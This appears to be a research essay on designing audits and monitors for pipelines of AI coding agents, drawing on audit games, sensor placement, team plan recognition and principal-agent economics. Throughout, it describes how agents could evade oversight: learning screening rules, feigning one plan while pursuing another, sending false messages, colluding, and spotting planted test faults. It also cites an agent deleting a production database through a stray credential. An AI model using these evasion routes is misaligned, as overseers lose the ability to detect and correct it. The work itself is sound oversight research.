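This gives c = 3.75, with a 62.5% chance of review for the payment code and 37.5% for the database. The violator can expect to gain at most 3.75. The internal tools need no reviews because a violation there is worth only 2. If the company always reviewed the payment code, the violator would attack the database and gain 6. If it reviewed all three areas with equal probability, the violator would attack the payment code and expect to gain about 6.7.

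Sampling in proportion to value, as financial auditors do, would leave the violator with 4.4. It would also give the internal tools an 11% chance of review, although no violator who knew the odds would choose them. But if each violation caught also carried a penalty of 10.7, one review would be just enough to make all three areas unprofitable. The best odds of review would then be about 48%, 36% and 16%. The company would have to review the internal tools too, because otherwise they would be the only area where violators could cheat without risk.

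This example assumes that the company loses whatever the violator gains, but Blocki and colleagues allow the two amounts to differ. Their method assumes the violator will choose a particular target and finds the inspection odds that are best for the company in that case. It repeats this for every target and picks the result that is best for the company. For a given punishment, this is a standard optimisation problem. Choosing the punishment at the same time makes it much harder, but their algorithm can get as close to the best answer as the user wants in a reasonable time.

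*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the method to auditors who can each examine only some of the targets, for example because one reviewer understands the payment system and another understands the database. It also allows a different punishment for each target. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) consider an organisation that divides a resource among people who all want more of it, but that can audit only some of their requests. The organisation's best policy combines targeted random audits with changes to how much people receive. A company could do something similar when agents ask for more computing time or wider access.

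These models generally assume that an audit finds the truth. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification and finite numbers of agents among the cases its results don't yet cover. Both apply to a company with 40 coding agents and reviewers who miss half the problems in the work they read, so it should treat the exact percentages from any such model as rough guidance.

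### Do AI agents meet the assumptions?

Audits deter only if those being watched know something about the odds of being checked, take those odds into account when choosing what to do, and lose something if caught. Field trials suggest that people often respond to a higher risk of audit, but for software agents each of the three conditions is doubtful.

An agent that starts every task with no memory of earlier ones can't learn the audit rate from experience, the way Munich's fare dodgers learned to recognise inspectors. The company can state the rate in the agent's instructions, but the agent would have to believe it. An agent with access to the company's code might find the screening rules. It would then know which work the reviewers are likely to skip, and the stated average rate would no longer matter to it.

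Many failures, such as those from a misconfigured tool, don't involve a choice to break a rule. Avenhaus considers a similar case on public transport, where some passengers own a monthly ticket but have left it at home. Including them makes no significant difference to the model, because there are still plenty of deliberate fare dodgers to deter. But in a pipeline where most failures are honest mistakes, changing the odds of a check would have little effect on how many occur.

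It is also unclear what an agent would lose if caught. A dishonest employee risks losing their salary and reputation. A company can withdraw an agent's permissions or shut it down, but this deters the agent only if it prefers to keep running or to finish its task. Shutting down one coding agent may not deter the other 39, even if they run on the same model. If the loss L is zero, the formula g/(g + L) gives a threshold of 100%, so detection would have to be certain to deter the agent.

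Developers could try to create a loss through training. In reinforcement learning, they score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If a violation raises the score by g when auditors miss it and lowers it by L when they catch it, it changes the score by (1 − p)g − pL on average, as in the inspection game. In principle, training would then discourage violations when p is above the same threshold, even if the model had no information about the odds. But it would also favour any kind of violation that the auditors usually miss. OpenAI has chosen not to reward or penalise its models based on what its monitors find.

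The people responsible for agents are easier to deter than the agents themselves. An employee who gives an agent more access than the rules allow, or a supplier paid for each task its agents complete, can understand an audit policy and has something to lose. A company may therefore deter more misconduct by tying audit results to the person or firm responsible for an agent than by telling the agent the audit rate.

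### If audits detect without deterring

The sampling results from the previous section hold whether or not audits deter anyone. Audits can also prevent later failures by leading the company to stop a faulty agent. Suppose each transcript has an independent 3% chance of review and reviewers notice every failure. An agent that produces 20 failures a day will then produce about 33 on average by the time reviewers catch one, which takes less than two days. Von Stengel analyses a case where getting caught ends the game but has no other penalty. If an inspectee violates in each of ten periods and two inspections are placed at random, the inspectee gets away with fewer than three violations on average before the first inspection.

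Strategic behavior has its largest effect on the best way to divide the reviews. A strategic violator looks for the least-watched target, while accidental failures happen regardless of which targets are watched. Suppose instead that one accidental failure is equally likely in any of the three areas of code, and that a review prevents the damage. The table compares the average loss from this failure with the loss from a strategic violator.

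| How the company uses its one review | Loss from a strategic violator | Average loss from an accidental failure |
|---|---|---|
| Always the payment code | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Best mix against a violator | 3.75 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to value | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Equal odds | 6.7 | 4.0 |

Always watching the payment code is the best choice against accidents but one of the worst against a violator. For accidents, the company should put each review where the expected damage is greatest, and it gains nothing from being unpredictable. If the internal tools failed far more often than the payment code, the company might do better to review those instead.

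A company that doesn't know which kind of failure it faces can still compare how much it would lose by preparing for the wrong one. Using the mix instead of always watching the payment code raises the average loss from accidents by 0.5 and lowers the average loss from a violator by 2.25. The mix is the better choice if more than about 18% of failures come from someone or something that looks for the least-watched area. But it never reviews the internal tools, so the company wouldn't learn how often they fail. Giving them a 5% chance of review would fix that, and would raise the highest average loss a violator could cause only from 3.75 to 3.94.

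## Choosing agents by their place in the pipeline

Unlike the payment code in the last example, whose review revealed nothing about the customer database, agents in a pipeline hand work to one another. Monitoring one agent can therefore also reveal the results of what others did earlier. How much it reveals depends on that agent's place in the pipeline.

A *directed graph* makes this precise. Each agent is a node, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first passes work to the second. In the software company's pipeline, arrows run from the planner to the 40 coding agents, from every coding agent to each of the four reviewing agents, from the reviewing agents to the merging agent, and from the merging agent to the product. To keep the counting simple, the graph leaves out changes that reviewing agents send back.

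### Measuring a chokepoint

An agent *dominates* the product if every path from the incoming requests to the product passes through it. We can test this by deleting the agent from the graph and checking whether any path remains. The planner and the merging agent both dominate the product. No coding or reviewing agent does, because work can go through one of the others instead.

The planner is still a poor place to look for bad code, because it finishes with a task before any agent writes code for it. The merging agent is a better place to look for failures that start with a coding agent, because it is the only agent on every path from there to the product.

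Many pipelines have no such agent. The *minimum vertex cut* is the smallest group of agents that together block every path. For failures that start with the coding agents, the merging agent is a cut by itself. If the company removed it and let the reviewing agents release the changes they approve, the smallest cut would be all four reviewing agents. By Menger's theorem (1927), the size of the smallest cut equals the largest number of paths that share no agents. A company that adds separate routes to remove a bottleneck therefore needs monitors in more places.

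*Betweenness*, which the sociologist Linton Freeman introduced in 1977, gives every agent a score. For each pair of nodes s and t, it takes the share of the shortest paths from s to t that run through agent v, and it adds up these shares:

betweenness of v = sum over all s and t of (shortest paths from s to t through v) / (all shortest paths from s to t)

If the product is counted as a node, the merging agent scores 45, each reviewing agent 20.5 and each coding agent 0.15. The planner scores 0 because no node comes before it. Adding a node for the queue of requests would give the planner and the merging agent 46 each, although the pipeline itself would be the same.

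Betweenness can also hide a gap in monitoring. If one coding agent gets permission to release its own changes, the merging agent's score falls only from 45 to 43, even though it is no longer on every path and the smallest cut has grown to two agents. A company therefore needs to look at cuts to find out whether work can get past a monitor, though betweenness can help to rank agents in a tangled network with no small cut.

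Even a perfect chokepoint reduces only the number of places to watch, and there can still be too much to review there. If each of the 10,000 coding transcripts leads to a change and the reviewing agents reject a fifth of them, 8,000 changes a day still reach the merging agent, and the company can carefully review only 300. The merging agent also handles finished code without the transcript showing how a coding agent arrived at it.

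### Actions that never reach the merging agent

Only released code has to pass through the merging agent. Coding agents also run commands and call outside services while they work, and these actions take effect without a merge. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database acted directly on the company's storage, so a monitor on a merging agent would have missed it.

To cover such cases, the graph needs a node for each thing outside the pipeline that an agent can change, such as the production database or a cloud account, and an arrow to it from each agent that can change it. If all 40 coding agents can reach the database, the smallest cut between them and the outside world grows from one agent to 40, so the company has to watch every coding agent.

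The company can shrink the cut again by redesigning the pipeline. If the coding agents have no credentials of their own and must send every outside request through one gateway, the gateway and the merging agent form a cut of two. The gateway can be an ordinary program that logs each request and holds the dangerous ones for review.

This works only if the graph has no missing arrows. A company that draws its graph from design documents will probably miss routes like the stray access token at PocketOS or the request from one agent to another at Anthropic. It can find some of these routes by searching its machines for stray credentials and its logs for unexpected contacts between agents, though logs record only routes that agents have already used.

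### Placing a limited number of monitors

When the smallest cut is too large to watch, a company has to decide which agents to leave out. Krause and Guestrin's *Optimizing Sensing* studies the same kind of choice, such as where to put sensors to detect contamination in a water network quickly, or which blogs to read to learn about the biggest stories. For a pipeline, let F(A) be the expected number of failures that monitors on a set of agents A would catch. The company wants to choose A to maximize F(A) with at most k monitors.

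It can't simply try every set. With 500 agents, there are about 250 billion billion ways to choose ten. But a good choice is easy to find if F has *diminishing returns*, which mathematicians call submodularity. This means that a monitor adds at least as much to a small set of monitors as it would to a larger set that includes the small one. If B contains all of A, and agent v is in neither:

F(A plus v) − F(A) ≥ F(B plus v) − F(B)

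In the software company, a monitor on a reviewing agent could catch many bad changes if it were the only monitor. It adds much less once the merging agent has a monitor too, because approved changes go through both agents. A ranking by betweenness doesn't account for this overlap and puts the four reviewing agents right after the merging agent.

The *greedy algorithm* starts with no monitors and repeatedly adds the one that would catch the most additional failures. Suppose a company can afford two monitors and has records of 100 past failures. A monitor on agent A would have caught 52 of them, and monitors on B and C would have caught 50 each. B and C have no failures in common, but A shares 26 with each. The greedy algorithm picks A first and then B or C, for a total of 76. The best pair is B and C, which would have caught all 100.

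In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a limit on how far the greedy algorithm can fall short. Suppose the best set of k monitors catches OPT failures. Adding that whole set to the monitors already chosen would catch at least OPT − F(A) more. Because returns diminish, at least one of its k members would catch 1/k of that amount by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well, so every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most:

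(1 − 1/k)^k × OPT

With two monitors, the gap is at most 25% of OPT, so the greedy pair always catches at least 75% as many failures as the best pair. With more monitors, the gap can approach 1/e of OPT, or about 37%, so the guarantee for any number of monitors is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. No fast algorithm can guarantee more for every problem of this kind unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

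Leskovec, Krause and colleagues used this result in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (2007). They modelled each outbreak, such as a contaminant entering a water network or a story spreading between blogs, by when it reaches each node. They showed that several goals have diminishing returns, including detecting as many outbreaks as possible and limiting the number of people affected before detection. A fault that spreads from one agent to the next fits the same model, and catching it early keeps later agents from building on it.

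A faster version of the search uses the fact that a monitor's gain can only shrink as the set grows, so an old estimate of the gain is an upper limit. The algorithm updates the estimate for the most promising candidate, and if the new estimate is still higher than all the others' old ones, it picks that candidate without updating the rest. It ran about 700 times as fast as the simple greedy algorithm. It also chose blogs much better than rules of thumb such as picking those with the most links, probably because popular blogs tend to cover the same stories.

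Monitors may also differ in cost. Suppose a company has $100, and one monitor costs $1 and catches two failures while another costs $100 and catches 100. A greedy algorithm that looks for the most failures per dollar picks the $1 monitor first, which leaves too little money for the other. Leskovec and colleagues therefore run the algorithm twice, once counting costs and once ignoring them, and keep the better result. This guarantees at least half of the usual 63%.

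Their method for checking a finished placement may be more useful in practice than either guarantee. When all monitors cost the same, a company starts with the number of failures its current monitors catch, then adds the k largest gains it could get from adding one more monitor. No set of k monitors can catch more than this total. In the earlier example, A and B catch 76 failures and C would add 24, so no pair can catch more than 100.

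### What the guarantee assumes

The 63% is a share of the failures that the best placement would catch. If the best placement of ten monitors would catch only a tenth of all failures, the greedy choice is guaranteed to catch only about 6% of all failures.

Adding a monitor must also never make oversight worse. A sensor that is always right meets this condition, but a company that adds a monitor with many false alarms might find fewer real failures than before.

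The assumption of diminishing returns can also fail. One coding agent might remove a permission check because the same check exists elsewhere, while another removes the other copy for the same reason. Each change looks reasonable by itself, so a monitor on either agent alone finds nothing, but someone who sees both changes finds the problem. Because neither monitor adds anything on its own, the greedy algorithm may choose neither. The algorithm has the same difficulty with collusion and with small harms that are visible only in aggregate.

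The company also has to know F, which it would usually estimate from past or simulated failures, so the resulting placement may do badly against new kinds of failure. *AgentSoV* has tested placement in teams of language-model agents, but most of this research concerns physical sensors and computer networks, where it's easier to simulate how trouble spreads.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that failures don't depend on where the monitors are. *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, considers an adversary who chooses the measure by which the placement is judged. For example, an attacker might be able to target either the payment code or the database, each of which needs its own monitor. The first monitor doesn't improve the worst case, because the attacker picks the other target, but adding the second does, so returns no longer diminish. The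 paper's algorithm does at least as well in the worst case as the best placement within the budget, but may need somewhat more monitors than the budget allows.

*Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues) applies the same algorithm to sensors that may fail by accident or through tampering. Overseers can also vary the placement at random, as in an audit game. *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments* (Krause, Roper and Golovin) gives a method for choosing the probabilities that is close to the best possible, provided that the returns from adding sensors diminish for each fixed attack.

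### How much teammates need to watch one another

Agents in a pipeline can watch each other, as well as being watched by an outside monitor. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, asked how much monitoring a team needs when no agent has the bandwidth or computing power to watch all the others all the time. They called this the *monitoring selectivity problem*, which earlier researchers had raised but not explored in depth. Kaminka (2001), in *On the Monitoring Selectivity Problem*, argued that much of multi-agent research can be seen as dealing with versions of it.

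The question arose from problems with two simulations. Kaminka and Tambe had helped build helicopter pilots for ModSAF, a simulated battlefield, and players for RoboCup, a simulated soccer competition. In one ModSAF mission, three helicopters had to fly to a waypoint, where two attackers would land while a scout went ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor missed the waypoint, so the attacker flew on with the scout. In another run, an attacker didn't receive the scout's message to join it and waited on the ground indefinitely.

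The researchers collected dozens of reports of similar failures. The agents detected none of them, because each assumed that its teammates were acting with it unless told otherwise. People watching the simulation usually noticed quickly. Constant messages between the agents were impractical because the helicopters were in hostile territory, the traffic would have been too heavy, and in some cases the radio itself had broken.

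Kaminka and Tambe instead had the agents infer each other's plans from visible behaviour, a method called *plan recognition*. Each monitoring agent has a library of plans a teammate could be following, arranged as a tree from general plans down to specific actions. It marks every plan that fits the behaviour it sees. The table shows how four of the team's plans look to an observer.

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
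|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | Fly | Flies |
| Wait at the waypoint | Land | Flies |
| Halt on orders | Land | Lands |
| Join the scout | Fly | Lands |

An attacker that has landed could be waiting or halting, so the monitor has to keep both possibilities in mind. It then combines its guesses about each agent into hypotheses about the team. Teamwork has failed if the members are following different team plans, but the same observations often fit some hypotheses with a failure and some without one. Kaminka and Tambe rank the hypotheses by their coherence:

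coherence = number of agents / number of different plans they are following

If all three helicopters are waiting at the waypoint, the coherence is 3. If each is following a different plan, it is 1.

An optimistic monitor picks the hypothesis with the highest coherence. It never raises a false alarm, as long as each agent's real plan is among the plans it marks. When the team agrees, full agreement is one of the hypotheses, and no hypothesis with a disagreement can have a higher coherence. But the optimistic monitor misses any failure that could be mistaken for agreement. A pessimistic monitor picks the hypothesis with the lowest coherence, so it catches every disagreement but raises false alarms.

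No consistent rule based on coherence alone can avoid both kinds of error. If an agent behaves the same way under two plans, the monitor sees the same behavior whether or not the agent has switched between them. The rule must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

The researchers tested these rules on all eight combinations of helicopters detecting or missing the waypoint, six of which left the team divided. With one attacker as the only monitor, the optimistic rule caught four of these six failures and raised no false alarms. The pessimistic rule raised an alarm in all eight cases. Their centralised algorithm uses both rules and trusts the result when the rules agree, as they did in four cases. In the other four, the monitor would have to check by some other means, such as a radio message.

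### Key agents

When the attacker was the monitor, it missed two failures because the scout flies both when the team is flying the route and when the attackers are waiting. When the scout was the monitor, it caught all six failures with the optimistic rule, because the attackers fly when following the route and land when waiting. The scout would do less well if some of the team were flying the route and others were joining the scout, since the attackers fly under both plans.

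Kaminka and Tambe call an agent *key* for a pair of plans if a monitor can always tell the two apart from that agent's behaviour. Let M(P) be the set of plans that a monitor considers possible while the agent carries out plan P. The agent is key for plans P and Q if these sets have nothing in common:

M(P) ∩ M(Q) = ∅

A team will provably detect every disagreement, with no false alarms, if four conditions hold. All members must carry out each team plan together, with no subteams following different team plans. Every pair of plans must have at least one key agent, and every member must watch the key agents using the optimistic rule. Finally, an agent's real plan must always be among those its monitors consider.

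To see why, suppose two members are following different plans, P and Q, and a third agent is key for that pair. If the key agent is following P, the member following Q will notice, and vice versa. If the key agent is following some other plan, its behaviour can't fit both P and Q, since the two plans would then share a possible explanation, so at least one member will see that the key agent isn't following that member's plan. The same argument applies if the key agent is one of the two members.

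This distributed algorithm is simpler than the centralised one because each agent needs only one hypothesis, which can be wrong about the details, and nobody has to verify the alarms. Kaminka and Tambe counted all three helicopters as key agents, so in their example the method didn't reduce the number of agents to watch. But the proof requires only one key agent for each pair of plans. In the table of plans, the scout and one attacker cover all six pairs, so the pilots shouldn't need to watch the other attacker.

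The software company could use the same idea. Suppose the planner changes the format of customer IDs during the day, and some coding agents miss the message. An agent that works on page layout would write the same code either way, so watching it wouldn't show whether it got the message. Five agents that work on billing would write visibly different code if they missed it, which makes them key agents for this change even if they aren't chokepoints and handle little of the work.

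Watching key agents detects only disagreements. If all three helicopters miss the waypoint, they still agree with one another, so nobody raises an alarm. In the study, this counts as a correct result because the teamwork hasn't broken down. Coding agents that run on the same model could also all misread an instruction in the same way without being noticed. In preliminary results, more than 30% of the reported failures involved a breakdown between agents, so the method may not have been able to detect most of the others.

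Explaining a failure was also harder than detecting it. In one case, the scout correctly saw that the attackers weren't following its plan, but concluded that headquarters had ordered them to halt when they actually hadn't received the scout's message.

Sometimes a team needs its members to do different things. For example, two helicopters shouldn't come out of hiding to fire at the same time, and two coding agents shouldn't rewrite the same file. The effects of the two rules are reversed for this kind of failure, so picking the highest coherence catches every conflict but raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe didn't extend the result about key agents to these cases.

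For RoboCup, the researchers used logs that recorded each player's plan, so they didn't need to infer the plans. They measured how long players took to agree again after one switched plans. The goalkeeping group of their 1997 team took about 33 time steps on average without communication and 6 with it. Their 1998 team, whose players were better at observing the field, took 13 without communication and 4 with it. Losing communication significantly worsened the 1997 team's scores but not the 1998 team's. An agent that understands its surroundings well can apparently get by with less information about its teammates.

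### Overhearing messages and larger teams

Agents on separate computers often can't see each other act, but they exchange messages. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Overseer, a system that infers a team's progress from these messages. They tested it on a simulated evacuation of civilians by a team of 11 to 20 agents. With 11 agents, a 15-minute run would have required about 50,000 messages for regular status reports, or about 2,000 for reports of the start and end of every plan. Overseer needed only the 100 or so messages the agents were already exchanging.

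Overseer compensated for limited information by assuming that teammates agree, so one message from a transport helicopter changed its estimate for the whole transport group. It also used silence as evidence. If agents normally send a message before starting the next step, the lack of one suggests that they haven't started it. The system identified the team's state correctly 84% of the time on average, compared with 4% without this knowledge of how the team works.

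Overseer's predictions of the next messages were less accurate in two runs with more failures, which is when an overseer most needs accurate information. Overseer had learned its predictions from successful runs, so they were less reliable when agents failed, for example by crashing or no longer responding.

The number of hypotheses about a team can grow exponentially with its size. Kaminka and Bowling, in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, avoid this with an algorithm called YOYO, which tracks only the hypotheses in which all the agents agree. If none of these fits the observations, the agents must disagree. With 3,000 simulated agents, YOYO took less than half a second to check the team, while the earlier method took 400 to 650 seconds. But YOYO can't identify which agents disagree, so someone would have to investigate further.

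Kaminka and Bowling also reduced how much watching the proof requires. For each pair of plans, agents that aren't key need to watch only one key agent, as long as the key agents all watch each other. In the software company's pipeline of 46 agents, everyone watching everyone would take 2,070 one-way links, and everyone watching the five billing agents would take 225. For the change in customer IDs, the newer result requires only 61.

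Even this was too much for the soccer players, who could usually see only two or three key teammates at a time. In thousands of recorded game situations, their view met the new condition only about 5% of the time. Kaminka and Bowling suspected, but hadn't proved, that a weaker condition would be enough and would cover more than 70% of the situations. They also pointed out that any agent can become a key agent by reporting its plan, so a team could ask for reports only when behaviour is ambiguous. A single central monitor, however, may still have to watch every agent in the worst case.

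### Agents with unknown plans or goals of their own

These proofs are about cooperative agents that choose from known plans. The evacuation team had about 40 team plans. A language-model agent can complete a coding task in too many ways to list, and it may do something that nobody anticipated. If its behaviour fits no plan in the library, a monitor can't tell a clever shortcut from a failure. The monitor will also accept any behaviour that fits a known plan, even if it is harmful. For example, an agent that copies customer data while it runs ordinary tests may look like any other agent running tests.

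The protection against false alarms also depends on the plan library being complete. If two agents agree on a sensible plan that the library lacks, their behaviour may most closely match two different plans in it. An optimistic monitor would then report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

The helicopter results also show why cooperation matters. When only the scout missed the waypoint, it kept flying, as the attackers expected it to do while they waited. Neither attacker could tell that anything was wrong, but the scout could because it saw them land. The only agent able to report the mistake was therefore the one that had made it. A cooperative scout would report it, but one with a different goal could stay silent, and the failure would go undetected even though everyone was watching the right agents.

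An uncooperative agent can also mislead an observer. Key agents are useful because their behaviour reveals which plan they are following, but an agent could carry out the visible parts of one plan while pursuing another. Overseer is even easier to mislead, because it assumes that agents send truthful messages and don't try to avoid being overheard. One false message could lead it to the wrong conclusion about a whole group.

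The company could use a monitor outside the team that relies on records the agents can't alter, such as a log of every command, so that detecting a failure no longer depends on a faulty agent reporting itself. But if the monitor can't tell from those records which plan an agent is following, the limits on a single monitor apply again, and the company has to accept missed failures, false alarms or the extra work of checking the ambiguous cases.

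## Economic theory of agents that monitor each other

Kaminka and Tambe built their helicopter pilots to cooperate, so a pilot that noticed a disagreement would report it. Economists who study teams usually assume that people work hard, watch their colleagues and report honestly only if they gain from it. They call whoever sets the pay the *principal*, and ask how much the principal must spend to get honest work and honest reports.

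### When only the joint result is visible

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the basic problem in 1972. When people produce something together, the output doesn't show how much each contributed, so each has more reason to slack off than if they worked alone. If a release from the software company crashes, customers can see that some of the code was bad, but not which of the 40 coding agents wrote it.

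Suppose ten workers share their team's income equally, and each would work an extra hour for $30. The hour would bring in $100, so it is worthwhile for the team, but the worker would receive only $10 and so doesn't work it. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that if only the team's total is visible, no rule for dividing up exactly what the team earns can solve this. A principal can solve it by paying everyone a bonus when the team reaches its target and paying nobody when it falls short, because a worker who slacks then loses the whole bonus.

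But a worker who expects a colleague to slack off also expects to lose the bonus, and may as well slack off too. Alchian and Demsetz recommended a monitor who watches everyone's work and keeps whatever income remains after paying them. This gives the monitor a reason to watch carefully, which a monitor on a fixed wage doesn't have.

Software pipelines have a milder form of the team problem, because the version history shows which agent wrote each line. With enough time, the company can usually trace a crash to one change. Tracing it is harder when two changes cause the crash together, as when two agents each remove one copy of a permission check.

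### What colleagues know

In 1990, Hal Varian examined how a principal could use agents to monitor other agents. Wernerfelt (1990), in *Monitoring Agents With Other Agents*, a comment on Varian's paper, notes that Varian covers four versions of the problem, including two in which the agents can insure one another. Using agents as monitors is attractive because colleagues often have better information than an outsider. Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, point out that colleagues also get this information as a by-product of working together. A coding agent that builds on another's function soon finds out whether the function works, while an outside reviewer would have to spend part of the monitoring budget to learn the same thing.

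Gershkov and Winter find that letting workers see one another's effort replaces some of the principal's own monitoring only when their efforts are complements, meaning that one person's effort is worth more when the others also work. In that case, a worker who sees a colleague slacking has less reason to continue, and anticipating this discourages the colleague from slacking. When efforts are substitutes, the principal should monitor just as much as if the workers couldn't see one another. A coding agent probably won't stop working because another agent did a poor job, so a software pipeline may lack this deterrent even if the agents can see all of one another's work.

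Lending to poor households is the best-known practical case of peer monitoring. *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) credits it with much of the success of the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, where neighbours had to pay a penalty if a borrower defaulted. The neighbours could watch the borrower more easily than the bank could, but they took on risk that the bank was better able to bear. Later evidence suggests that the penalty may matter less than Stiglitz thought. *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gine and Karlan, 2008) studied a bank in the Philippines that removed shared liability from randomly selected groups of borrowers, and found no increase in defaults after three years. However, these groups had already screened their members while the liability was in force.

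Adding monitors can also weaken each monitor's incentive to check. *Performance monitoring by managerial teams* (Liang, Rajan and Ray, 2016) allows for the possibility that managers who monitor the same workers will leave the monitoring to one another. The software company could avoid this by making one reviewing agent responsible for each change.

### Collusion between a monitor and a worker

A monitor who discovers something damaging can report it or accept a bribe to keep quiet. Tirole (1985) argues in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that such collusion can considerably reduce both supervision and communication within an organisation.

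In the standard version of Tirole's model, only the worker knows whether they are highly productive. A productive worker can pretend not to be and earn the same pay for less effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the worker's real productivity, and can hide it but not forge it. If the pretence is worth 10 to the worker, the worker will offer up to 10 for the supervisor's silence. The principal can prevent this deal by paying the supervisor 10 for each report, but that reward uses up everything the principal gains from the information.

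Bribery is usually inefficient, which helps the principal. If a worker's bribe of 10 is worth only 6 to the supervisor because they have to conceal it, the principal can match it with a reward of 6 and keep the other 4. The principal can also make it less valuable for workers to pretend to be unproductive by offering less work and less pay to anyone who claims to be, but this loses output from workers who are telling the truth.

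Collusion also complicates the case for large penalties. In Avenhaus's treaty example, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, a violator would pay the inspector up to 10 to overlook a violation. If the penalty were 99, much less frequent inspections would be enough, but the violator would then pay a bribe of up to 100.

*On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) studies a supervisor who monitors effort, and finds that the possibility of collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs if the supervisor's reports are *hard information*. For example, the promise of a reward can make reporting credible, so the workers put in the effort and the principal never has to pay the reward. Tirole's principal can't avoid paying in this way, because some workers are productive whatever the incentives.

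The worker may also pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) concludes that the principal can ignore this possibility if monitoring costs little and is likely to produce information.

The software company can make its reviewing agents' reports harder to forge by requiring each reported fault to come with a test that fails whenever the fault is present. Anyone can rerun the test, so a reviewing agent can't invent a fault. But the agent can still approve a bad change, and an approval looks the same whether the agent checked the code carefully or not at all.

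### Testing monitors with planted faults

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) starts with a restaurant owner who employs someone to compare the till with the bills every night. If the owner pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, the employee can invent one. If the bonus is for reporting no mismatch, the employee can report none without counting. With a flat wage, the employee has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

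Rahman proposes that the owner secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights the employee is paid only for reporting a mismatch, and on other nights only for reporting no mismatch. The employee has to count the money to know which report will earn the wage.

The general version has a worker and a monitor, for whom checking costs 1. The principal tells the worker to slack off on a random 10% of occasions, without telling the monitor. The monitor earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting slacking. A monitor who always checks earns 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of checking. A monitor who always gives the same report without checking also earns 1 on average, so slightly higher payments make checking the better choice. If the principal tells the worker to slack off on only 1% of occasions, the payment for correctly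 reporting it has to rise to 100. The principal can make both slacking and checking as rare as it likes, but the rarer they are, the larger the payments must be.

Many organisations already use such tests. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens. He also mentions that tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, sometimes include images whose quality is already known. Some organisations repeat a sample of their human auditors' checks for a similar reason.

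Suppose the software company plants faults in 100 of the 10,000 changes its four reviewing agents examine each day, or about 25 for each agent. A program inserts each fault after the coding agent has finished and records it in a list that no agent can read. If a reviewing agent misses a planted fault, the program removes it before the change reaches the merging agent.

Very few planted faults are enough to find a reviewing agent that approves everything. That agent will miss every one, while an agent that catches 90% will miss three in a row only once in 1,000 times. Twelve planted faults a day, three for each agent, would therefore do. Measuring recall takes more faults, perhaps 25 a day for each agent, which would test each one on 500 after 20 working days. If an agent catches 450 of them, its recall on faults of this kind is about 90%, give or take three percentage points. Random review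 would need more than five months to find 100 natural failures.

A reviewing agent that flags every change would catch every planted fault, so the company has to count false alarms too. Rahman's payment rule would treat every flag on a change without a planted fault as a mistake. That works in a restaurant where only the owner takes money, but about 20 of the company's changes contain real failures, and an agent shouldn't lose credit for finding one. The company therefore has to check flags on changes without planted faults before scoring them. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false alarms a day, so the company could check only a random sample of these flags.

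The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. If they all come from a short list of programming errors, an agent might catch nearly all of them and still miss most real failures. The company could reuse its own past failures, but these would be a poor test of whether an agent can catch new kinds.

In Rahman's model, a worker who is told to slack off produces nothing, so each test of the monitor loses some output. The principal could avoid this loss by giving the worker a harmless instruction instead, such as to wear different socks, and asking the monitor to report their colour. The company could hide an unusual comment in the code and require the reviewing agent to quote it. A correct quote would show that the agent had read that part of the code, but not that it would recognise a fault there.

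The test also fails if the worker tells the monitor about it. Rahman found payments that remove the worker's reason to volunteer the information, but with only two people, nothing can stop the monitor from buying it. The company avoids this problem by having a program plant the faults, so the coding agents don't know about them. But a reviewing agent that can compare the change with the coding agent's transcript might notice that the coding agent didn't write the faulty line.

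### Checking agents in groups

A company that can't check every agent separately may still be able to check whether a group of them has succeeded together. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021) ask how a principal should form these groups. The principal monitors each team, and its members don't monitor one another.

In the model, each agent chooses whether to work or slack off, and working makes success at the agent's own task more likely. The principal puts the agents into groups, up to a fixed number of groups. For each group, the principal learns only whether all the members succeeded, and pays bonuses if they did. The principal wants the cheapest arrangement in which everybody working is the only equilibrium. If everybody working only had to be one of several equilibria, the grouping wouldn't affect the cost.

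Under the stricter requirement, Halac and colleagues prove that the principal always uses the full monitoring capacity and makes the groups equal in size, or different by at most one member if the numbers don't divide evenly. They also prove that some optimal arrangement mixes agents with low and high effort costs in every group. To form n such groups, the principal puts the n agents with the lowest costs in the first rank, the next n in the second, and so on, then assigns agents of the same rank to different groups.

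For example, suppose working costs 1 each for agents A and B and 2 each for agents C and D. Each agent succeeds 90% of the time when working and 45% of the time when slacking. The table shows the average total bonus the principal has to pay. The middle three arrangements use a capacity of two groups.

| What the principal can check | Average total bonus |
|---|---|
| Each agent separately | 12 |
| A with C, and B with D | 16 |
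| A with B, and C with D | 18 |
| A, B and C together, and D alone | 20 |
| All four together | 36 |

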